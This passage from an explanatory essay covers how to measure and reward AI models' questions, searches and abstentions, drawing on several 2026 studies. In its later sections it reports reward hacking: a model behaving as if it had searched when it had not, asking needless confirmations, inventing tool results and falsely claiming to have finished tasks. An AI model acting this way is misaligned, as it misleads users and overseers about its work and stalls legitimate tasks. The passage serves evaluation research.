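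A higher rate isn't always better, because some gaps don't affect the result. *LHAW* (2026), the source of these tasks, also uses a language model to judge the questions that models ask. It reports that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked questions, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, 26% of trials with questions included some that asked for too little, rising to 48% among those where the task failed. This suggests that poor questions contribute to failure, although harder tasks could also cause both.

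In *LHAW*, a program plays the user, so needless questions don't take up a person's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses needless questions more directly. It measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on 700 software tasks, and trains models to ask useful questions that a user can answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests five models on 48 tasks, each in one complete version and six with missing or ambiguous information. The complete version shows whether a model can do the task when it knows what the user wants.

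### When "I don't know" is honest but uninformed

Of the 152 news questions on which Mistral Small didn't search, it chose "not enough information" on 90. These answers may have been honest, just as the rain forecaster was honest when she said 30% every day without reading the charts. But GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which usually searched, got 83% of the news questions right. At that rate, searching would have turned about 75 of the 90 abstentions into right answers. (Some may be errors in the test, which used a second model call to convert Mistral's reply into one of the options.)

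Most grading rules wouldn't single out these answers. Plain accuracy scores them the same as wrong guesses. With a 1-point penalty for errors, Mistral averages a respectable 0.31 on the news questions, even though it skipped the search on four in five of them. Xie and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure on an answerable question, but they don't distinguish a model that searched and found nothing from one that never searched.

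Pathirage and Srijomkwan's score does make that distinction. A product with a search tool loses a point if it abstains without using the tool, while a product without one earns a point for abstaining. The score therefore measures each answer against what the product could have found out.

A tester could apply the same idea to forecasts. Suppose a model must give the probability that a company made a profit last quarter, and the accounts are already online. The model could skip the search and report 70% because 70% of similar companies made one. Under the quadratic rule, it would get a high score of 0.91 if the company made a profit. But a model that read the accounts would score 1 every time, so skipping the search loses 0.21 on average across such companies. The tester can measure this loss by comparing the model's score with that of a reference forecast made after a search. A comparison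 with a crowd's estimate would show only whether the model beat the crowd.

Subtracting the reference score doesn't change the model's incentive to search, so to strengthen it the tester would still have to make the search require less effort or raise the reward for accuracy.

### Rewarding the effort itself

The director could not see whether the analyst had done her interviews, but a developer can read a log of a model's reasoning and tool calls. If he can see the effort there, he could reward it directly instead of inferring it from the answer, which would seem to solve moral hazard.

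Experiments with such rewards have mostly produced more activity, some of it useless. When He and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning, the reasoning grew longer, but the later growth tended to coincide with the model repeating itself in cycles. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. Rewarding only the calls in successful answers doesn't fully solve this. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used a tool made one model call the tool more often. This gave the tool more chances to help, but also led to more harmful calls on problems the model could already solve.

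A log can also show a search when the model didn't look anything up. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe "calculator hacking", which first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They classify this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They also track "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. A developer who simply rewarded each search or question could encourage both behaviors.

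Logs are more useful when the developer knows which steps a good solution needs. *Synthesize and Reward* compares the model's tool calls with those in a known solution. Rewarding the model only for covering the required steps would encourage extra calls, so it also penalizes calls above a budget. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* first trains a model to use its tools, then rewards only right answers. In the second stage, the model still made three to five calls per question, while a model trained only in that stage made about one. But in most real research, nobody knows in advance where the answer lies, so the developer can count the searches but can't tell which ones were worth making.

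People outside the company may not be able to count a model's searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had to disregard their search figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash because their method of detecting searches didn't work for that product.

A developer can use a log to check what a model claims to have done, even when the log isn't enough to judge whether the work was good. Williams and colleagues used another model to grade samples of ChatGPT conversations and found that GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in 65 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.4 in 207. The rate of false claims to have completed a task stayed at about 260 per 100,000. The grader makes mistakes, and these rates are low, but a user who sees only the answer can't tell which replies are affected.
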